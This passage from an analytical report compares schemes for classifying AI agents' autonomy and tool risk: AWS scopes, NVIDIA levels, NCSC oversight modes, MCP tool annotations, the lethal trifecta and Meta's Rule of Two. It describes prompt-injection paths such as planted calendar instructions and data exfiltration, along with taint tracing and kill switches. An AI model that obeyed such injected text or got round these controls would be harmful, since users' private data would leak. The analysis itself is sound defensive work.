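Effect on the world is the hardest of the three to assign. After an investigation, the DevOps Agent writes a plan for fixing the fault, and AWS says it can also write instructions for another agent to implement. If that second agent changes the code, the change would not have happened without the DevOps Agent, even though the DevOps Agent is read-only. An assessor who looks only at the DevOps Agent's permissions will miss this effect.

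### How academic accounts divide the question

Researchers separated reading from acting long before LLM agents existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can take over from a person into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. A calendar assistant that cannot book would score high on acquiring and analysing information and at the bottom on implementation. It would score somewhere in the middle on selecting an action, because it proposes a time but the user chooses.

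Huang's decisions about queries and sources fall under acquiring information, and those about combining and ranking fall mostly under analysis. "No agency" describes only the implementation of actions. The model can't be used to settle what "agency" should mean, because it is about automation, and its main test of a design is how automation affects human performance rather than what an attacker could do. But Parasuraman and colleagues also observe that automation changes people's work instead of merely replacing it, which matters for Scope 1. A person who books a meeting by hand after reading the assistant's suggestions is checking a shortlist, and may miss things on the calendars that they would have seen by searching personally.

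Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a yes-or-no definition. They identify four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency:

- underspecification, meaning that the system can reach a goal without being told how;
- directness of impact, meaning that its actions affect the world without a human in between;
- goal-directedness, meaning that it behaves as if designed to achieve a particular measurable objective;
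- long-term planning, meaning that its decisions build on each other or look far ahead.

An example from Chan and colleagues supports Huang. Someone compiling a literature review with a search engine has to type the queries, open the papers, follow up the bibliographies and take notes. Another system might need only the topic and search the literature by itself, so the user would no longer decide which papers were relevant. Chan and colleagues count this second system as more agentic, even though it need not change anything on the sites it visits.

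Directness of impact, however, supports AWS's criterion. A calendar assistant that can only suggest bookings affects the world less directly than one that can make them. But directness is only one of the four characteristics and is not enough on its own. Chan and colleagues describe many factory robots as highly autonomous but without agency, because they work within a factory and affect only the product they are supposed to make. A robot that welds car doors makes permanent changes without anyone approving each weld. AWS's criterion would put an AI system that did this in Scope 3 or higher.

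*The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses the same four characteristics as a loose description of agentic systems rather than choosing a formal definition. Lassiter and Bent group perceiving, understanding and manipulating an environment into one dimension, separate from autonomy. Under both accounts, a system can have some agency without write access.

AWS's best academic support seems to come from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). One of their four dimensions is efficacy, the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it. They hold that an entity unable to influence its environment "is not an agent". They grade efficacy from E.0 to E.5 according to how much a system can change and where it operates. A system that can only observe receives E.0, whether its environment is simulated, physical or "mediated" (where the system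 affects the outside world only through people).

The scale's grades weaken this support. The original ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 without tools, gets E.2 because its answers can influence what people think and decide. AlphaGo, which played its own moves at Go, gets only E.1 because the game is a contained simulation. A read-only calendar assistant also gives answers that people act on, so by the same reasoning it should get E.2 and not be treated as a pure observer. E.0 would then cover only systems whose output influences nobody, and few organisations would pay for those.

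Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest a numerical measure of control called empowerment, which is an agent's capacity to influence what it will sense in the future. They expect it to approach zero for an agent that only observes, since such an agent cannot modify its environment. This doesn't follow if the agent chooses what to observe, because empowerment measures how much information the choice of an action can carry into later observations. Suppose an assistant can open any one of eight calendars, each with different contents. Its choice determines what it reads next, so its empowerment for that step is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, even though it changes none of the calendars. A workflow that always opens the same calendar has only one option, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The measure therefore distinguishes an agent that chooses what to read from a fixed workflow, even when neither can write.

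### Which part of the dispute changes the controls

The dispute over the name of Scope 1 is largely verbal, because a fixed workflow with read access to two calendars needs the same permissions, logs and input checks under either name. A manager skimming the four scopes could still take "no agency" to mean "no risk", but AWS states in its May post that governance "is still required" in Scope 1, and Huang gives no example of anyone being misled. The name he proposes, "Read-Only Limited Agency", would cover every read-only agent and so hide the difference between a fixed path and a self-directed one. His matrix then has to restore that difference with separate levels of autonomy.

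The controls do depend on whether the model chooses its own searches. In a fixed workflow, AWS ties each tool to a step, so a designer can grant access to only the data that step needs. A model that chooses its own searches needs standing access to anything that might be relevant. Fixed checks outside the model still limit what data it can reach, but a check that approves each record separately can miss what the records reveal together. The employee who asked about sales might have been entitled to see the team's targets and its holiday calendar, but not to learn who was ill.

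For this reason, Huang recommends different controls for read-only agents depending on their autonomy. For the least autonomous, a person approves queries, the agent uses only pre-approved sources, and each session is limited to one query. For agents with more autonomy, he replaces these with limits on volume, such as 100 queries a minute and an alert when a session collects more than 10,000 records. For the most autonomous, software learns the agent's normal behaviour, flags deviations of more than three standard deviations and can revoke access automatically.

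Huang does not explain how he chose these numbers, and they are probably best read as illustrations. His fraud-detection agent may make 100,000 queries an hour, almost 17 times the rate of 100 a minute, and triggers an alert only after accessing 50,000 customer records in a session. Limits like these could catch an attempt to copy the whole database, but would not catch an agent that opened one person's file for the wrong reason.

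To investigate that kind of misuse, an organisation needs a record of why the agent opened the file. AWS's table of controls first lists capturing an agent's reasoning under Scope 3. Its Scope 1 measures include activity logs, change tracking and audits of the path the system took, but none of these records the agent's reasons. If an organisation puts an agent that chooses what to read in Scope 1 because the agent cannot write, its logs may show that the agent opened the file but not why. Huang avoids this by recommending that the fraud-detection agent's audit trail include its reasoning.

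An agent that starts its own work also raises a problem of identity. When an employee asks a question, the system can restrict the search to records that the employee may see. A monitor that runs overnight has no employee whose permissions it can use, so someone has to decide in advance what it may read and who may receive its findings. Until AWS adds a scope for self-directed, read-only agents, an organisation using the matrix could combine the read-only permissions of Scope 1 with the monitoring and reasoning logs of Scope 3, and add the approval controls of Scope 2 only when the agent can do something that needs approval.

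## Classifying by independence from human direction

Huang's fraud-detection agent cannot change anything, but it decides which transactions to investigate. It does not clearly fit any of AWS's scopes, but it would rank high on a scale of independence from people. Such scales measure either how freely a system chooses its own steps or how little a person is involved while it works. A program that files invoices every night by the same fixed steps works unsupervised but chooses almost nothing, whereas a research assistant may plan all its own searches and still need its user's approval before opening each page.

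### Who sets the path

By February 2025, nine months before AWS published its matrix, the chip maker NVIDIA had released a scale based on how far the model controls the order of events. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* numbers the levels from 0 to 3. Applied to the calendar assistant, they look like this:

| Level | What happens after a request | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Inference API | The software calls one model once. | The user pastes in two calendars and the model lists the free times. |
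| 1. Deterministic system | The software makes several calls in a fixed order, whatever the user typed and whatever the models return. | The software fetches both calendars, one model lists the free times, and another drafts a message to Priya. |
| 2. Weakly autonomous system | The model chooses between branches at points that a designer fixed in advance. | If no slot is free, the model either checks next week or suggests a shorter meeting. |
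| 3. Fully autonomous system | The model decides which tools to call and when, revises its plan, and decides when to stop. | The model keeps searching, opens a vaguely titled entry and settles on that slot. |

Level 3 differs from Level 2 in that its workflows can loop. Engineers draw a workflow as a graph, with an arrow from each step to every step that could come next. At Levels 1 and 2, the arrows never lead back to an earlier step, so a designer can list every possible run. At Level 3, the model can read a result and then call any tool again, so the graph has arrows back to earlier steps.

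Reid and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it runs such a loop. By that test, every agent is at Level 3, and the lower levels classify programs that are not agents. The scale therefore helps a team decide whether to build an agent or a fixed workflow, but it cannot rank one agent above another. NVIDIA still used the same four levels in its advice to businesses, updated in July 2026, alongside limits on an agent's running time, computing resources and network access.

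### Counting the paths

A Level 2 workflow with three yes-or-no branches has at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, because each branch at most doubles the number. A designer can draw and check them all in an afternoon.

A Level 3 agent that has five tools and freely chooses one at each of ten steps can produce 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 different sequences. An eleventh step would multiply that by five. Checking just the ten-step sequences at one minute each, without a break, would take a person more than 18 years. The true number of sequences is higher, because this count includes only which tool the agent uses and not how it uses it, such as which person it searches for.

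A security engineer mainly wants to know whether an outsider's text can reach a tool that can take a serious action. Nobody needs to check every sequence, and most would be pointless. Suppose one of the five tools reads incoming email and another sends email. The dangerous order is reading before sending, which an agent avoids only if it never reads email (4¹⁰ sequences) or never sends any after its first reading (10 × 4⁹ sequences). These total 3,670,016. In the other 6,095,609 sequences, about 62% of all those possible, the agent follows the dangerous order.

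In the workflow with eight paths, the designer could find the paths where this happens and rearrange them. The designer can't do that in a free loop, because the model chooses the order while it runs.

### Taint tracing and loops

Taint tracing follows untrusted input through a system. Software marks everything the input has touched, then stops sensitive tools from running on marked material or asks a person to authorise them again. If marked text enters a model, the model's output is marked, and so is any tool call based on that output. NVIDIA treats every action that follows untrusted data as potentially under an attacker's control, because the software can't determine which part of an LLM's input produced a given part of its output.

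At Level 1, an engineer can trace the data before the system runs, and changing the order of steps is often enough to make it safe. For example, a model might read a customer's email and then pick the account to update, so a deceptive email could steer that choice. If the software instead picks the account from the customer's login before opening the email, the email can't affect which account gets updated. At Level 2, the engineer has more paths to check but can concentrate on the ones that contain untrusted data.

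This method stops being useful when an agent works in a loop. When the calendar assistant opens the vaguely titled entry, it receives a description that anyone who sent an invitation could have written. From then on, the model's input contains marked text, so its choice of slot, the booking and the confirmation are all marked as well. If the user then asks for something else in the same session, the mark carries over to that task. The mark is still accurate, but it no longer distinguishes one action from another, so the software must either block every sensitive tool or keep interrupting the user.

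NVIDIA recommends taint tracing at Level 3, although it calls it "almost intractable" there in the general case. These statements are consistent if the recommendation means tracing during a run, because software can record that untrusted text has entered a loop even though nobody can predict where it will travel. The other recommendation for Level 3 is to sanitise untrusted data when the agent retrieves it. If neither measure is feasible, the last resort is to require approval for every sensitive tool.

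Marking data more precisely can reduce the interruptions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tests information-flow control, which labels individual pieces of data and checks the labels against a policy before a tool runs. The agents also use two models, so that the one that plans does not see untrusted text directly. The other model, which has no tools, reads that text, and the planner handles the result without opening it. Under the same security standard, the agent without information-flow control needed 1.5 to 2.6 times as many human approvals as those with it, while completing as many tasks.

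No attack succeeded in these tests, because the set-up assumed that a human reviewer would stop any harmful call that a prompt injection caused. The tests therefore measure how many interruptions a given standard of security requires, but not whether reviewers meet that standard. They also suggest that taint tracing fails in loops mainly when the software treats everything the model has read as a single block.

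Some tasks will still require the planner to use information from untrusted text. To discover that Priya's entry is a leftover, one model has to read the description and the planner has to act on the result. The designer could block hidden instructions by restricting the answer to "free" or "busy", but a false description could still produce a bad booking.

### Higher autonomy without higher risk

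According to NVIDIA, a system's behaviour is harder to predict at higher levels, which makes it harder to work out what untrusted data could do, but Levels 0 to 3 are not a scale of risk. The risk lies mostly in the tools, such as those that complete a purchase, send an email or move a robot. A fixed workflow with a sensitive tool can be fairly safe if untrusted input never reaches that tool, as can a free-running agent that has no sensitive tools and whose output is checked before anyone uses it.

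Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and software, combines tool power and workflow complexity in a single scale. NVIDIA accepts that this gives a quick estimate of overall risk, but keeps the two separate so engineers can see which one to fix.

The company bases its claim about tools on its early experience of securing agents and gives no figures, but the reasoning is good. An attack needs a way for the attacker's text to reach the agent and a harmful effect that the text can trigger. More autonomy creates more routes between the two, but extra routes make no difference if either is missing.

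It is hard to decide which tools are sensitive. According to an NVIDIA article, if an agent has no tool for sensitive or physical actions, the main risk from manipulating it is misinformation. But the article also lists data exfiltration through tools that render Markdown, a simple code for formatting text, and displaying formatted text does not seem like a sensitive action. The article suggests treating a tool as sensitive if it acts for users in a way that requires their delegated authorisation. Opening a private mailbox requires this, so many tools that only read data are sensitive under this broad definition, and the claim that risk lies in the tools is plausible. If only purchases, messages and physical changes count as sensitive, the claim understates the risk from agents that read private data.

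The path-based scale fixes a classification problem in AWS's Scope 1, which requires both read-only access and a fixed workflow. It separates a fixed workflow from a self-directed system that only reads data, even when the two have identical permissions. It also puts the program that files invoices at Level 1, where an engineer can see that a misleading invoice might change one field in the accounts but nothing else.

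The scale does not measure what a system is allowed to do or whether anyone supervises it. A workflow that deletes old records every night is at Level 1, while a research assistant that can only read is at Level 3. An agent that asks for approval before each purchase and one that never asks are both at Level 3.

### What the user does

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It names each level of its scale after what remains for the user to do. The paper illustrates the levels with a hypothetical agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. At every level, the agent receives the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

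| Level and role | How the research gets done | The user's control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and searches, and the agent suggests queries or summarises a report when asked. | Runs the whole workflow |
| 2. Collaborator | The two share a plan. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data. | Can edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks which topics to explore further. | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
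| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off. | Can approve or reject |
| 5. Observer | The agent produces the entire report. | Can read the logs and switch the agent off |

The model, tools and environment are the same in every row. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a strong model consult its user before every action, or let a weak one work alone on a simple, well-defined task. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) also separates autonomy from capability in its levels. The same model may power both a copilot at Level 1 and an autonomous agent at Level 3, which differ only in whether a person approves actions first.

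Security teams can reduce an agent's independence without replacing the model. *Separating Capability from Permission* sets out five levels, from "hands on" to "mind off", and argues that an agent should not operate at a level above the accountability its organisation is prepared to accept. Most real applications are expected to stay in the lowest three levels.

Autonomy is awkward to measure when it is treated as a design decision. Feng and colleagues suggest "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A new tool that can alter a database could invalidate the certificate, because the agent would need to ask the user at different points. They propose finding an agent's level by first running it on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at Level 5.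 If not, a user gives approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level.

But this procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which depends on its capability. An agent that never consults anyone but fails most of its tasks would not qualify for Level 5, even though its developers designed it to run alone. The same agent with a better model might qualify. This ranking is backwards for security, because an incompetent agent that nobody supervises should cause more concern than a competent one.

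*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) inspects the program's code instead. Applications built with AutoGen, a toolkit for creating agents, have a setting for human input, and an application scores as more autonomous if that setting is "never". It also scores higher if it keeps no logs. Feng and colleagues object that code does not capture how the user and the agent interact. That matters to a designer, but an assessor who needs to know whether anything stops the agent from booking a meeting unasked will probably learn more from the setting. (Whether users read what they approve is another matter.)

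Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent, because in systems with several agents, one often gives work to the next. An agent can therefore be at Level 1, where the user directs it closely as an operator, even when no human is involved. A security team using this scale should count only human involvement, or at least record separately who the user is.

### Levels modelled on driving automation

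Car makers faced a similar vocabulary problem earlier. The Society of Automotive Engineers' standard SAE J3016 divides driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). A Level 2 car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. Regulators, manufacturers and insurers use these levels, and the requirements increase at higher levels.

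Jim Reavis, chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, wanted something similar for AI agents. Six weeks after the Alliance published Huang's reply to AWS, Reavis (2026) offered six levels as a basis for discussion in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, and said he was unsure whether they were worth developing.

| Level | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | Perform every action, using information from the AI | A chatbot answers questions |
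| 1. Assisted | Approve each action | An assistant shows each email before sending it |
| 2. Supervised | Approve a plan or a batch of actions | An agent reorganises a program through dozens of changes |
| 3. Conditional | Set limits, and decide the cases that exceed them | An agent approves expenses of up to $1,000 |
| 4. High autonomy | Watch for anomalies and intervene | An agent monitors security and fixes problems continuously |
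| 5. Full autonomy | Give strategic oversight | An agent sets its own goals |

Reavis considers Level 5 unsuitable for any business today because the controls it would need do not exist. Between Levels 1 and 5, the scale makes distinctions that AWS does not. AWS's May criterion places an agent that carries out an approved plan, one that stays under a spending limit and one that people merely watch all in Scope 3 or higher. But a person who reads a plan for forty changes has a chance to spot a bad one before it happens, whereas a person watching for anomalies may see it only afterwards.

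The levels also determine who must approve a deployment and how often they should review it. In Reavis's sketch, a business owner could authorise a Level 1 agent and review it once a year, while a Level 4 agent would need an executive to accept the risk in writing, and perhaps a weekly review. An agent might also drop from Level 3 to Level 1 automatically during a security incident. Software has to enforce these limits, because a policy that confines an agent to test systems has no effect if the agent's account can also reach live systems.

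The comparison with driving is weakest where agents differ in what they can do. Cars have much the same controls, so a Level 2 car and a Level 4 car differ mainly in independence. But one of two equally independent agents might control a thermostat and the other a company's bank account. Reavis writes that autonomy alone does not determine risk, and proposes combining each level with the type of action. An agent handling payments would then need approval for every transaction at Level 1 and limits on amounts and recipients at Level 3.

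Level numbers have no shared meaning across scales. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* compares several scales that define Level 3 very differently. A Level 3 car drives itself with a human as fallback. On a scale of human oversight, Level 3 means that the human does not veto the system's action. On the scale from LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, it means that the model picks a single action from a list that people have defined. On NVIDIA's scale, it means that the model runs in an unconstrained loop. Calling a product "a Level 3 agent" therefore conveys little unless the speaker names the scale.

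The dispute about reading comes up again at the lowest level. Reavis describes the risk at Level 0 as "minimal because the AI has no action capability", though the controls for that level include preventing information leaks. This reasoning, which AWS also used for Scope 1, overlooks the risk of disclosure.

Level 0 is also inconsistent with the rest of the scale. Levels 1 to 5 depend on what people decide, but a system belongs at Level 0 if it cannot act. If posting briefings to a dashboard does not count as an action, Safin and Balta's Autonomous Monitor has "no autonomy" on this scale. *A Survey on Agentic Security* has a similar Level 0, for systems that only make recommendations. Both scales are meant to measure independence, but their Level 0 separates systems that only read from those that can also write.

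### In, on and out of the loop

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses a simpler division. On 20 August 2026 it published interim advice for organisations that build or run agents, after several incidents in which AI systems did things that nobody had sanctioned. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports three arrangements:

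- With a human in the loop, people approve actions before they occur.
- With a human on the loop, people monitor the agent and can intervene.
- With a human out of the loop, the agent operates without human review.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are easy to confuse. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) lists the arrangements in an order that matches "on the loop" with a person approving each step, which Turner describes as "in the loop". A company policy that requires a human "on the loop" should therefore specify what that person must do and when.

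This kind of level is only loosely tied to an agent's software. The NCSC suggests that organisations might first run experiments during office hours, when more people are available to watch, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. An agent with the same code, model and permissions might therefore have a human on the loop in the afternoon but not at night. An auditor who examined only the agent's permissions would miss this difference, and a new staff rota can make the level out of date without any technical change.

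The NCSC does not rely on the human's role alone. It advises organisations to decide how much autonomy the agent needs and then to limit its "blast radius", meaning everything it could affect if it malfunctioned or an attacker took it over. That includes its credentials, the data it can see and the networks it can reach. Heaton describes a four-level scale for network access:

1. The agent has unrestricted internet access.
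2. It can reach only an approved list of destinations.
3. It can reach only the service that runs its model.
4. It has no external access, and the model runs inside the same isolated environment.

Unlike the autonomy scales, this network scale uses higher numbers for tighter control. It applies equally to agents that can write and agents that can only read. An unsupervised agent at network Level 4 may be safer than a closely watched one at Level 1, because it has no connection for sending data out. Heaton points out that an approved list of destinations closes a route for leaks that read-only permissions leave open.

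The advice also calls for organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent at once. Turner reports that this may require cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the model, as well as ending its process. This ability matters most when people only monitor the agent, because shutting it down may be their main way to intervene.

### The same systems on different scales

The scales disagree most about systems that choose their own steps, work unsupervised or make changes, but don't do all three. The placements below follow each scale's own definitions, although a few are debatable.

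| System | AWS | NVIDIA (0–3) | Feng and colleagues (1–5) | Reavis (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow that suggests meeting times | Scope 1 | 1 | 1, operator | 0 |
| Program that files invoices by category | Scope 3 or higher | 1 | 5, observer | 3 |
| Fraud-detection agent that can only read | Unclear | 3 | 5, observer | 0 |
| Calendar assistant that plans its own searches but asks before booking | Scope 2 | 3 | 4, approver | 1 |

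The fraud-detection agent is at the top of two scales and the bottom of another. Rankings also differ widely for the calendar assistant in the last row, which Feng and colleagues put second from the top and Reavis puts second from the bottom. Both scales take the approval step into account. Reavis considers the person in charge when the agent asks before each action. Feng and colleagues consider an agent that does all the planning and asks only about consequential actions to have already taken over most of the work. An agent that proposed every small step for approval would be at Level 1 on both scales.

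A scale based on the human's role helps identify who could have caught a mistake, which a list of permissions or a workflow diagram doesn't show. It is much less useful for classifying what an agent reads, because approval usually covers consequential actions and few designers would make a user approve every page an agent opens. Feng and colleagues also admit that an agent may find it hard to tell which actions are consequential.

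Even a Level 1 operator, who is in charge throughout, can ask for a summary of a report without seeing an instruction hidden in it. The user's role does not show whether outsiders wrote any of the text that reaches the model. NVIDIA's analysis addresses this by tracing untrusted data through the system. But in a free loop, any tool can follow any other, so assessing what an attacker could achieve has to start with the list of tools.

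## Classifying tools and their combinations

Classifying each tool allows finer distinctions than giving the whole agent one level. AWS's May criterion moves an entire calendar assistant to Scope 3 because of its booking tool, whereas an assessor who classifies each tool can restrict the booking tool without restricting the search tool. But some tools are dangerous only in combination, so the more recent approaches classify the set of tools available in a session, a period of work during which everything the model has read stays in its input.

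### Function, access and risk

In January 2025, about 140 experts met at a NIST workshop to discuss how to sort agents' tools. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published that August, lists seven approaches they raised. Four are based on a tool's reliability, the form in which the agent uses it (such as text or robot commands), how easily people can monitor its effects, and how much discretion the agent has in using it. The other three, which bear most directly on security, are based on the tool's function, access pattern and risk.

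Tools fall into three groups by function. Perception tools include internet search and internal databases, reasoning tools include calculators and scratchpads, and action tools include tools for logging in, running code and making phone calls. Developers can use these groups to see what an agent can do, but the groups are a poor guide to permissions. For example, NIST lists calendar software under action, although searching a calendar changes nothing.

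Sorting by access pattern combines what a tool may do with whether its surroundings are trusted. NIST illustrates the combinations with types of agent:

| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Retrieving documents to support an answer | Operating one application | Coding in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted | Deep research on the web | Using a browser | Using a whole computer |

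Unlike AWS's distinction between reading and changing, this grid separates an agent that reads the company's own documents from one that reads strangers' web pages. However, the grid doesn't record whether the agent can see private data or send it anywhere, so a web research agent with access to all company files falls in the same cell as one with access to none.

A risk-based classification would consider how severe the possible harm is, whether it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. NIST offers no table for this and observes that the answers depend on the deployment. The same email tool is riskier in a law firm than in a test environment with invented messages. Only the organisation using a tool can therefore judge its risk, though the developer can describe its function.

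### The four MCP hints

MCP has a small classification of tools built in. An MCP server offers tools, and the client, which is the part of the agent's software that connects to servers, decides whether to run a call or ask the user first. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach labels called annotations to each tool. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post on MCP's official blog, explain the four that describe behaviour:

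| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
| Destructive | It may delete or overwrite things, not just add them | True | Show a warning |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | It deals with outside parties, such as websites | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

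The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that can change something. A tool that creates calendar entries is not destructive, because it only adds, and not idempotent, because calling it twice creates two entries. A tool that sets an existing meeting's time to 3 p.m. is destructive, because it overwrites the old time, and idempotent, because a second identical call has no further effect.

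Under the worst-case defaults, a tool with no annotations counts as one that may delete things and interact with outsiders. Many servers supply no annotations, however, and Hungerford and colleagues report that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

Clients also use the hints differently, according to *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026). The coding assistant VS Code Copilot asks for confirmation before running any tool unless its server has marked it read-only, a label that only concerns whether the tool makes changes. ChatGPT's developer mode displays each tool as "READ" or "WRITE". Claude Code uses the read-only hint to decide which tools can run at the same time, which affects speed rather than approval.

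The server's author writes the annotations, and MCP does not check them against the tool's code. A dishonest author can label a tool that deletes files as read-only, and a careless one can add a delete function to a read-only tool and forget to update the label. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint. MCP's C# documentation advises clients never to decide whether to use a tool based on hints from untrusted servers.

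This can work for a company that runs its own servers and can check the labels. It helps much less when a user installs a stranger's server, because most clients treat installation as a sign of trust. Hungerford and colleagues recommend network controls or sandboxing (isolating the software from everything else) wherever an organisation needs a guarantee that data cannot leave.

A fixed label also doesn't suit tools whose effects depend on the arguments they receive. If a tool can either read or delete files, its author has to mark it destructive even for calls that only read. The Model Context Protocol's Tool Annotations Interest Group, chartered in April 2026, is considering a draft that would let a client check with the server before a particular call.

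### Proposed labels for outgoing data and results

The four hints do not cover access to private data. A post about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), points out that a tool correctly marked as read-only and not open-world could still read passwords stored on the user's computer. The open-world hint is also too broad because, as Dumbris explains, it covers both reading untrusted input and sending data out. A web reader that lets in an attacker's text can therefore have the same label as an email sender that lets out the user's data.

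In a March 2026 discussion, MCP's contributors proposed three more hints. An "egress" hint would mark tools that can send data outside the system, for example by emailing or uploading files. A "sensitive" hint would mark tools that handle credentials, personal details or financial records. A "reversible" hint would distinguish moving a file to the bin from deleting it permanently.

SEP-1913, a draft proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would also label the results of tool calls. A mailbox search may return a newsletter or a salary letter, so a label on the search tool has to cover both. With labels on results, a client could allow the agent to send email after reading the newsletter but not after reading the salary letter.

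The proposal includes rules for combining labels. A session's sensitivity can rise but never fall, and a yes-or-no label stays on once any result has triggered it. These rules are cautious, but a long session may collect every label, which is also a drawback of taint tracing in a loop. The labels would still depend on the honesty and care of the people who run the servers.

None of this was part of the standard by the end of November 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to annotations in the July revision, and the interest group, which can only make recommendations, still listed labels on results as an open question. The July revision removed sessions from the protocol, as Model Context Protocol (2026) announced, so each request now reaches a server independently. The client must therefore check combinations, and it was already the only party that could see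 every server's tools.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against giving one agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the model collect the private data and send it to the attacker. This attack fails if any of the three is missing.

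Willison counts any web request as external communication, even one that only loads an image, along with any link that the agent displays for the user to click. Private data and untrusted content often come through the same tool, since a mailbox contains both. A single MCP server can supply all three. GitHub's server could read private code repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could publish what it found in a pull request (a proposed code change).

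More often, the user assembles the combination of tools. Hungerford and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers planted instructions in a Google Calendar event. The agent read the instructions through a calendar server, and the attack then relied on a separate tool that could run code on the user's computer. The calendar server's developer could not have known that the user would install the other tool. A label such as "safe" on a calendar or email search tool is therefore incomplete until someone knows which other tools are available in the session.

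Removing one of the three capabilities doesn't require anyone to recognise the attack. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of injections, calling 95% "a failing grade" in web security. If every hostile email had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 20 would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Models have become harder to fool since Willison wrote this, as the results for Claude Opus 5 show. The argument is therefore less urgent than it was in 2025, but it still holds for anyone who cannot accept occasional theft.

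### Meta's Rule of Two

Four months later, the owner of Facebook turned a similar idea into a design rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) defines three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in a session. If it needs all three and cannot restart with an empty input, it needs supervision through human approval or another reliable check. An agent either has or lacks each property, so there are 2³ = 8 combinations. The examples in the last four rows below are Meta's.

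| Properties | Example | What an attacker's text could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| None | A chatbot answers staff questions from the company's published price list | Nothing, because none gets in |
| A | A program summarises public web pages as plain text | A false summary |
| B | An assistant answers a manager's questions about payroll | Nothing, because none gets in |
| C | An assistant switches the office lights when its owner asks | Nothing, because none gets in |
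| A and B | A travel assistant searches the web and knows the user's private details, but a person confirms every booking | Bad advice, or a misleading request for confirmation |
| A and C | A research assistant browses and fills in forms, in an isolated browser without private data | Spam or unwanted form submissions |
| B and C | A coding agent changes live systems but reads only vetted sources | Nothing, as long as the vetting works |
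| A, B and C | An email assistant reads strangers' messages, searches the inbox and sends replies | Theft of private mail, or phishing messages to the user's friends |

The rule requires supervision only in the last row. A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost of Meta's article, labels every pair of properties "Safe", which is too strong because the rule is meant only to limit the worst consequences of prompt injection. Meta lists several problems that the rule does not address, including spam, misinformation, excessive privileges and the agent's own mistakes. For example, the coding agent could delete a live database without any attacker.

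Meta gives three ways to bring the email assistant within the rule. Developers could remove A by having it read mail only from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment with no sensitive data. To remove C, they could let it send mail only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. But an assistant whose drafts are checked can still send mail. Similarly, the travel assistant in the table counts as having only A and B because someone confirms its bookings, though it can still make them. An assistant with no booking tool would get the same classification. If users start confirming without looking, which Meta acknowledges can happen, the travel assistant has all three properties in practice, while the one with no booking tool still has only two.

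An agent's properties can also change during a session. Meta describes an agent that can read untrusted text (A) and communicate externally (C) while it browses the web, but loses C before it accesses internal systems. It must not regain C later in the session, because the model's input would by then contain both untrusted text and private data, and the agent would have all three properties.

Meta writes the path of an attack as A → B → C, but the first two steps of a theft can happen in either order. An agent that opens the private file (B) before the hostile web page (A) can still send the file's contents (C). Of the six possible orders, the two that end with C are dangerous, so software that watched only for A → B → C would miss B → A → C.

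### Two abilities in one property

Property C combines the ability to edit the company's records with the ability to send data out. The rest of this subject depends on separating the two, and an agent may have either one without the other.

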